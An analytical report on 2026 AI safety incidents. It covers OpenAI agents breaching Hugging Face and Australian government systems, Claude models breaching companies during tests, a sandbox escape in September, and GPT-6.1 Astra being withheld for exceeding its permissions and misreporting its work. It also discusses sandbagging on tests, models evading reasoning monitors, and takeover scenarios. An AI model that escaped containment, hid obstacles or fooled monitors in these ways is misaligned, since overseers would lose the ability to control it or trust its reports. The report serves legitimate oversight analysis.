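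OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to agents that had been breaking into its own research network. A different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, had also found keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials from the same set, which is how OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, but by then the attack had been over for a week.

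### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues analysed about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and written. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and the additional visits let them check that they had most of the relevant records. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own network, the quality of its safeguards and its response. They also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

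The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the records, though all the fakes the investigators found were small experiments.

The investigation is therefore good evidence of how the agents cooperated and why they attacked Hugging Face. It can't show whether OpenAI's staff handled the warnings reasonably, and most of what outsiders know about the staff's response comes from OpenAI.

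### A pause in training but not in sales

OpenAI's products stayed on sale throughout, including Sol. The company reported no effect on customers' data or on whether its products worked.

Development slowed much more. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let some of that work resume under tighter limits. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, though four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company was also cautious because Astra, which had no part in the breach,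 might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk rules.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety for the first time, and that work on customer products continued. Altman still expected to release new models soon and wrote that the pause would affect later ones.

OpenAI's pause delayed successor models but left its current products available, so the company could keep earning money while it made repairs. The government's order in June, by contrast, had taken Anthropic's products offline. A pause in training is therefore easier to afford than a recall, although a developer that pauses alone may still fall behind its competitors.

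Keeping Sol on sale was defensible because customers used it with protections that the test had left out. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If unprotected agents attacked infrastructure in half of their runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one attack in every 200 runs.

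OpenAI let research resume one workload at a time under new rules:

- Automated monitors must check the reasoning and actions of models at Sol's level or above whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.
- Serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- Riskier work needs stronger isolation, so that one broken control doesn't give a model access to the internet or to other internal systems.

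OpenAI was also writing clearer rules about who could stop a run or approve its restart, and training models to stop safely when a task was impossible. It estimated that monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it probably overstates the monitors' performance a little, since OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. The more important change is that the monitors now cover these tests. OpenAI already had monitors in July but had not applied them to the evaluations that led to the breach.

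### Another network failure in September

The new rules failed their first known serious test. On 20 September, a model in training was supposed to find obscure information without using the internet. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent at least 20 messages to an outside chatbot, including a question about the capital of France, according to Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*.

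The monitors caught it, and a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the training run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and more than two hours passed before anyone stopped it by hand. The questions were harmless, but a model capable of breaking into a company could do a lot of damage in two hours.

OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October with a stored copy of web material instead of live access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

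This second pause suggests the August repairs were incomplete, but it also shows some improvement. OpenAI detected the problem the day it happened and stopped the run before the model had done any known harm, whereas in July it had learned of the breach a week late.

### Incidents that came to light months later

After the breach, OpenAI searched its earlier training and tests for similar incidents. In mid-August it discovered that its models had accessed Australian government websites in June. OpenAI had asked one of them, an internal model, to research spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model gained non-public access to a Medicare statistics service, ran commands, and retrieved internal files and credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

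The other three Australian cases were milder. At one health institute, attempts to bypass access controls failed, and the material agents downloaded appears to have been public. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that on 2 October OpenAI disclosed a case at another Australian agency.

OpenAI first notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a general address that staff checked once a day, according to Axadle's *Australia condemns ‘unacceptable’ rogue hacking attack targeting OpenAI*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable", as News' *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government website* (2026) reported. Five days later, OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

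OpenAI's July announcement also led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during hacking exercises run by the security company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another test, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports that an internal research model stopped once it recognised it had reached a real system.

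Two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems*. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

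| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When it told those affected | When the developer's role became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Australian government websites | June | Mid-August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |

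Most of the delay came before the developers knew what their models had done. In the Australian case, OpenAI waited almost four more weeks after finding the problem. During such a delay, the victim can't cancel stolen credentials or fix the weakness that let the model in, and another attacker may find the same weakness.

How a developer classifies an incident can also affect when the public hears about it. OpenAI's agents had earlier used a German wiki to get around restrictions. The company treated this as misaligned behaviour rather than a security incident, so did not disclose it as promptly as the Hugging Face breach, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI has promised a reporting framework for misalignment, but Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws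 wouldn't cover these events. The Decoder reported that METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious investigated in depth.

### Why a check before release would have missed this

Rules that check models only before release do not cover models that developers keep for internal use. The US government's voluntary scheme for early access, for example, would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because the company never planned to release it.

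Sol went through government testing, and officials had approved its launch. But approving a product with safeguards doesn't mean the same model is safe to run without them in the developer's laboratory. Some of the contact with the outside world also happened during training, before there was a finished model to check.

A longer period of testing before release could even increase this danger. Suppose that each week of testing carries an independent chance p that a model escapes and does harm. Over n weeks, the chance of at least one such escape is

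P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% per week, four weeks of testing carry a risk of about 4%, and 26 weeks about 23%. These numbers are invented. Extra testing may prevent greater harm after release, but a regulator that demands it without setting standards for the sandbox may increase the risk during testing. A rule that covers cases like this one would have to apply to training and testing, including what models can connect to, who can stop a run and how soon the developer must tell victims.

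### Did aggressive testing prevent something worse?

Defenders of the developers can reply, with good reason, that these incidents came to light because the companies test their models aggressively and publish what goes wrong. OpenAI learned that its models could coordinate a serious attack, and it then strengthened its controls. If it had tested only models with their safeguards on, it might have found out much later, perhaps after criminals had stolen a model or removed its safeguards. Its disclosure also led Anthropic to find intrusions that two of the victims hadn't noticed. In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, a researcher said that some other companies might have been less open.

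But the tests also caused the harm, and Hugging Face itself contained the attack on its systems. OpenAI's alert came six days later, after agents had moved on to OpenAI's own network. Anthropic didn't notice its first incident for about three months. The reply also fits the Australian case poorly, because that model was answering an ordinary research question, the kind of work developers want their products to do, rather than taking a hacking test.

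The reply is a good argument for continuing to test dangerous abilities, but it doesn't justify testing them in an environment that the models can escape. Developers can test the environment first. Before restarting training in October, OpenAI had its own agents attack the new sandbox. They found ways out of their virtual machines and a hidden way to communicate. OpenAI fixed flaws in several of the machines and added checks for secret collaboration. Similar tests in the spring might have revealed the weaknesses that agents later used to reach Hugging Face.

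## GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that was not released

While OpenAI was repairing the test systems its models had escaped from, it was preparing to sell a new family of models called Astra. The first, GPT-6 Astra, came out in early September 2026. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of the next one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests the model had overstepped its permissions and given inaccurate accounts of its work. Developers rarely cancel a release because of how a model behaves. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model could do.

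### Which Astra models reached the public

OpenAI first slowed Astra's release on 7 August because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its risk rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

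OpenAI's rules therefore required stronger protection during development as well as at release. The Hugging Face breach had already shown that a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the new protections. The company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use, and required alignment tests before staff could use it. Even after those tests, staff use was restricted at first.

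| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, then paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | No customers, because OpenAI cancelled the launch it had planned for October |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Paying ChatGPT users and developers |

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) gives the order of the September release, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) lists the plans that included GPT-6.2.

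OpenAI withheld only part of the 6.1 generation. On 26 October, it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* shows that the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol also had a developer price before its successor arrived.

On 28 August, six days before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Soon after the release, *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, expressed alarm that GPT-6.1 already existed and that OpenAI could do most of the training for such a model within a week.

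### What was wrong with it

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation or on how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story, adds that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done.

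The two faults are worse together. Suppose an agent asked to update a sales report can't log in to the company's database, so it uses a colleague's password. If it reports this, the user can change the password and check what else the agent accessed. If it reports only that the task is complete, the user has no reason to do either.

OpenAI gave up a more capable product by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. The improvement in finishing tasks may also be connected to the model's faults.

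### Staying in scope without giving up

Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model runs into difficulty. A lazy model stops at the first obstacle, even if it could find a permitted way around it. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how training against laziness can make a model overstep. Suppose an agent can get past an obstacle only by doing something the user hasn't allowed. If it stops and asks, training gives it a score of s. If it pushes on, it finishes the task with probability f and scores 1 when it does. The grader notices the forbidden step with probability d and then subtracts a penalty L. Pushing on scores better on average when

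f − d × L > s

If f is 0.8, d is 0.5 and L is 1, pushing on scores 0.3, so training favours stopping if s is 0.4. But if the developer decides that the model gives up too easily and cuts s to 0.2, training favours pushing on, even though the step is forbidden. Raising the penalty L to 2 would lower the score for pushing on to −0.2. But graders also mistake permitted steps for forbidden ones, so a heavier penalty can teach the model to give up when it could have continued legitimately.

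Training can encourage inaccurate reports in the same way. If the grader relies partly on the model's own account, it is less likely to notice a forbidden step that the model leaves out. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the score for pushing on doubles to 0.6. This is only a possible explanation of what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI had not yet investigated the root cause when it cancelled the release.

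Developers can partly escape the trade-off with graders that are better at telling permitted steps from forbidden ones. OpenAI seemed to have made progress on this with GPT-6 Astra. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach, and added a tempting target in the surrounding security systems. Without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. (In the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the figure for Sol is 48%.)

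But AISI got the opposite result in its own simulations, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on third-party software outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra's written reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits before crossing them. The rate fell substantially when researchers told the model that anything they hadn't listed was out of scope.

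AISI's result makes OpenAI's decision harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered its most aligned model. But on AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra was itself a large step backwards, and OpenAI kept selling it. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI amended the system card to acknowledge that observing no failures did not show the model was reliable across settings.

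### What changed in seven weeks

Engadget reported that OpenAI kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6 and planned to use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days after the cancellation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI's frontier training was on hold for the first few of those days because of September's network failure, which involved a different model.

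The published comparisons are mostly with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a recent system card for GPT-6.1 Terra but none for GPT-6.1 Astra, and press reports on the cancellation give no scores for the withheld model. This makes it hard to tell how much of the original problem OpenAI fixed. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the main safety results from the new system card, and OpenAI's launch announcement gives the gains in ability.

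| What OpenAI examined | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests, especially of work as an agent | About the same |
| Reports on completed work | More likely to leave out known obstacles |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse on some tests, after which OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
| Awareness of being tested | More signs of it |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Better at evading it in some tests |
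| Multi-step professional work (Agents' Last Exam) | 5.2 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |
| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 9 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |

The result on obstacles is the most important because it resembles one of the two faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it in a section called "Blocker Deception". The new model may still be much more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI released it even though it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect, so the company evidently accepts some decline in accurate reporting, though outsiders don't know how much.

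The evidence on scope is more encouraging, though limited. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agents, where GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports OpenAI's warning to developers that the model may propose a next step and wait for approval when the user's intent is unclear. For developers who find this annoying, OpenAI suggests telling the model to continue on reasonable, reversible assumptions but to ask before doing anything destructive or irreversible. This distinction is sensible because users can usually correct a reversible mistake easily. But the advice also leaves part of the balance between scope and persistence to customers, who may prefer an agent that never interrupts them.

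It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is safer than the withheld model or only better at the tests. If a developer uses tests to find a fault in a model, trains against that fault and then runs similar tests, a better score may partly reflect training for the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised the tests. Thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, argues that a misaligned model could pass many of the company's published tests.

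One set of results may be an example of this problem. On OpenAI's own biology tests for its High level, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, but an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model noticed OpenAI's tests and held back. The gap could also come from differences in the questions used. Two other sets of outside biology results were mixed or weak.

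Besides testing Astra, OpenAI runs automated monitors on its work for customers, and these can stop an action that looks unauthorised. They also provide evidence from real use, where a model has fewer signs that it is being tested. However, the monitors depend partly on the model's written reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading that kind of monitoring when testers push it to. They are probably good at catching ordinary overreach but less dependable against deliberate concealment.

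### Why OpenAI could afford to refuse

Withholding a model costs roughly the extra money it would have earned each week over the model already on sale, multiplied by the number of weeks until a replacement is ready. Parallel development made both numbers small. GPT-6 Astra had been out for only 25 days when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived about seven weeks later. OpenAI's developer conference began the day after the decision, and the company still had a new product to announce there, always-on agents called dots that ran on GPT-6 Astra.

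After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. The GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that it now sometimes keeps that promise. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if withholding a model would seriously hurt its business, for example if it had no recent model on sale, or if the next version had the same fault and a competitor was pulling ahead.

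Cancelling the release also helped OpenAI look careful at a convenient time. It had just disclosed September's network failure, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. The benefit to OpenAI doesn't make the faults less real, and a company that gains goodwill from refusing a launch may be more willing to do it again.

If OpenAI can train most of a new version in a week, it can also replace a faulty model before it understands what caused the fault. The LessWrong commentary on GPT-6 Astra argued that pauses in training will not mean much at that speed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 came out, says that OpenAI now requires safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements slow its releases.

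### Internal use and outside checks

It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. The September decision was about public release. OpenAI conducts a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release, so a model can fail the last review and remain in use inside the company. If staff did keep using the model, OpenAI's rules would have required monitoring whenever it used tools.

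Inaccurate reporting could do more lasting damage inside OpenAI than outside. The GPT-6.2 system card warns that a model used for research could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments, and that such errors could weaken the safety measures for later models. If GPT-6.1 Astra helped to build or test GPT-6.2 Astra, its misreporting could have affected the evidence that OpenAI used to approve the replacement. Cancelling the public release would not have prevented this, though nothing published suggests that it happened.

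OpenAI made the decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but neither is independent of OpenAI. Outside organisations, including AISI and Irregular, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI has published no comparable outside results for GPT-6.1 Astra.

Outside checks matter less when a developer withholds a model than when it releases one, because wrongly withholding a model mainly costs the developer sales. But outsiders could better judge the later approval of GPT-6.2 Astra if OpenAI published the withheld model's scores next to its replacement's and let AISI run its scope test on both. They could then see how much the replacement had improved and roughly how bad a model has to be before OpenAI refuses to release it.

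## Anthropic's unreleased models and the gap with the public ones

A model can affect the public before its release, because its developer's staff may use it to build later models. METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI in its own research.

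### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. They interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's summary of the data it saw, quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes:

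- test scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- the computing power used in training, and how much more efficient training had become
- staff numbers, and which employees were behind which advances
- surveys of how much AI helped each team, and counts of the code they produced
- internal documents on research that models had done by themselves

Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics.

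The scores covered three unreleased models, which METR knew only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second between August and September, and the third between September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Readers can't tell from the codenames whether Anthropic has since sold any of them under another name.

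Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends on how METR calculates it. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is not real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

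Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) also found strong evidence that AI progress had sped up, in three of four measures. But Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so AI's help with research may not account for all of the recent speed-up.

### What a point on the index means

Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark stops being useful once models get almost everything right, but an index can keep rising as harder tests join it. An index of this kind estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the results together. For one model on one benchmark,

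expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.2 (an invented value), a model five points more capable should score 73%.

Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and to tasks where a model works as an agent. Epoch AI's public scores still give some sense of scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier, at 162.

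### Two months or four

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart to compare the best model that most Anthropic employees could use with the best one available to the public. He found that the daily gap averaged about 5 points from late February to late September 2026, or 5.4 counting the weeks when a government order kept Fable 5 offline.

Dividing the gap in points by the rate of progress converts it to time. The rates come from Anthropic's April analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, as reported in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on that model's jump in capability. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its scores, one before and one after a chosen model. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. METR's later figure, which includes newer models, is very close at 1.9.

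| Assumed rate of progress | Points per year | Time to gain 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier rate | 15.5 | 3.9 months |
| 1.5 times that rate (METR's lower bound) | 23.3 | 2.6 months |
| Anthropic's rate after Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 2.1 months |
| 2.8 times the earlier rate (METR's upper bound) | 43.4 | 1.4 months |
| Anthropic's rate with the break at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 0.9 months |

The last row depends almost entirely on the jump to Mythos Preview, which the blog post itself considers a likely outlier.

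So the public was missing about four months of progress at the old pace, or about two months at the new one. The two-month figure is a better guide to how quickly Anthropic could now repeat the advance. Neither figure measures how long customers waited for a given model. Anthropic's staff began using an early Mythos Preview 105 days before Fable 5 gave the public a model of that class. The gap also varies widely around Brinton's average, growing when staff get a new model and shrinking when the company releases one. I would not trust these estimates to better than a factor of two.

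The same calculation shows why the gap may grow even if a developer doesn't become slower at releasing models. If r is the rate of progress and d is the delay before release, then

gap = r × d

A three-month delay used to produce a gap of 3.9 points, but at the current rate of improvement, 28.8 points a year, it now produces a gap of 7.2. To keep the gap at 3.9 points, a developer would have to test each model in about half the time.

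A wide gap also makes it harder for outsiders to see how fast AI is improving. thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady trend with one jump at Mythos Preview. The internal models rule out that interpretation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure for the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 given earlier in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included unreleased models.

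Benchmarks may exaggerate how useful the models have become. The index covers tasks with clear right answers, and METR acknowledges that progress on messier work may be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published anything as detailed.

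### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. At 1.9 times the old rate of progress, AI would supply about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR is very unsure of the 80% figure and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. In April, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. AI's contribution has probably grown since then.

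Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Staff answered quickly, and Todd notes that in an earlier METR study, software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

Even if the employees are right, the company won't progress 12 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that overall progress depends on productivity through a fixed power, ε:

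overall speed-up = (productivity gain)^ε

When staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, about 40-fold, which implies an ε of about 0.19. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the same fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, which implies an ε of about 0.40. A twelvefold gain would then speed up progress by 1.6 times on Anthropic's figures and 2.7 times on Greenblatt's. METR's estimate falls between the two. The comparison is loose because the staff's baseline was having no AI, while METR's is a period when they already had some.

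People still direct most of this work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps them do research and doesn't yet make major contributions to training on its own, though they saw signs that this might change soon. METR found no significant bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so it isn't confident about this.

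### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they relied on the redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret some of what Anthropic removed.

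Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said explaining what had driven the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a good reason not to publish the details, but a weaker one for keeping them from a government agency or a second group of reviewers bound to secrecy. thezvi wants Congress to demand the full report.

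METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

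In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR says she thinks Anthropic has passed the level its Responsible Scaling Policy calls "dramatic acceleration", which is a doubling of progress. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic could honestly argue either way. A company that sets a threshold like this should also say in advance how it will treat the uncertainty.

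### The argument against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, argues that delaying the release of a worrying model may do more harm than good unless the developer also slows down development and internal use. Its author is far from certain of this conclusion. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The post dates from around late June 2026, when Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview and the government had restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

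Suppose a company uses model A to build a stronger model B, and then uses B to build C. If A does most of the research and has goals that nobody intended, it may pass them on to B, and B to C. Eventually one of these models is capable of taking power from people. Testing that model just before its public release is very late, because it may fake good behaviour, talk people into releasing it, or escape from the company. Governments and businesses will also badly want to use it. On this argument, the time to intervene is before A starts the research.

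How much this matters today depends on how independently the models work. If people choose the experiments and check the results, A has less chance to shape B than it would in a company where AI runs the research. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is still closer to the first case. But internal use already carries some risk. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing.

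The post also argues that outsiders see less when the gap is wide. The public and its representatives can't respond to abilities they don't know about, a few companies gain power over everyone else, and independent safety researchers have to study weaker models. According to the post, giving access to selected partners leaves most of these problems in place. METR's study partly supports this argument, since the unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer, but it also shows that outsiders can learn about a model without using it. Anthropic could publish monthly index scores for its internal models, which would show the public a lot about the gap while helping attackers very little.

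Misuse is the most obvious objection. According to the post, delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but its effect over one to five years is unclear because a wider release also helps more defenders. The post predicts that delay will do harm in the long run if the worst dangers come from technologies that future AI invents. It adds that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but that a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering many defenders.

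The author thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. That is too high a bar for delaying a release, because attackers could have used Mythos to do enormous damage short of that while most of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

The post concedes that the biggest drawback of early release may be that it helps rivals, since other developers can use a public model for research or train on its outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. The gap between the two countries' public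 models might shrink, while the gap between their best models, including unreleased ones, stayed the same or grew. A longer delay before release could therefore protect the American lead but reduce the public awareness that the AI Futures Project wants.

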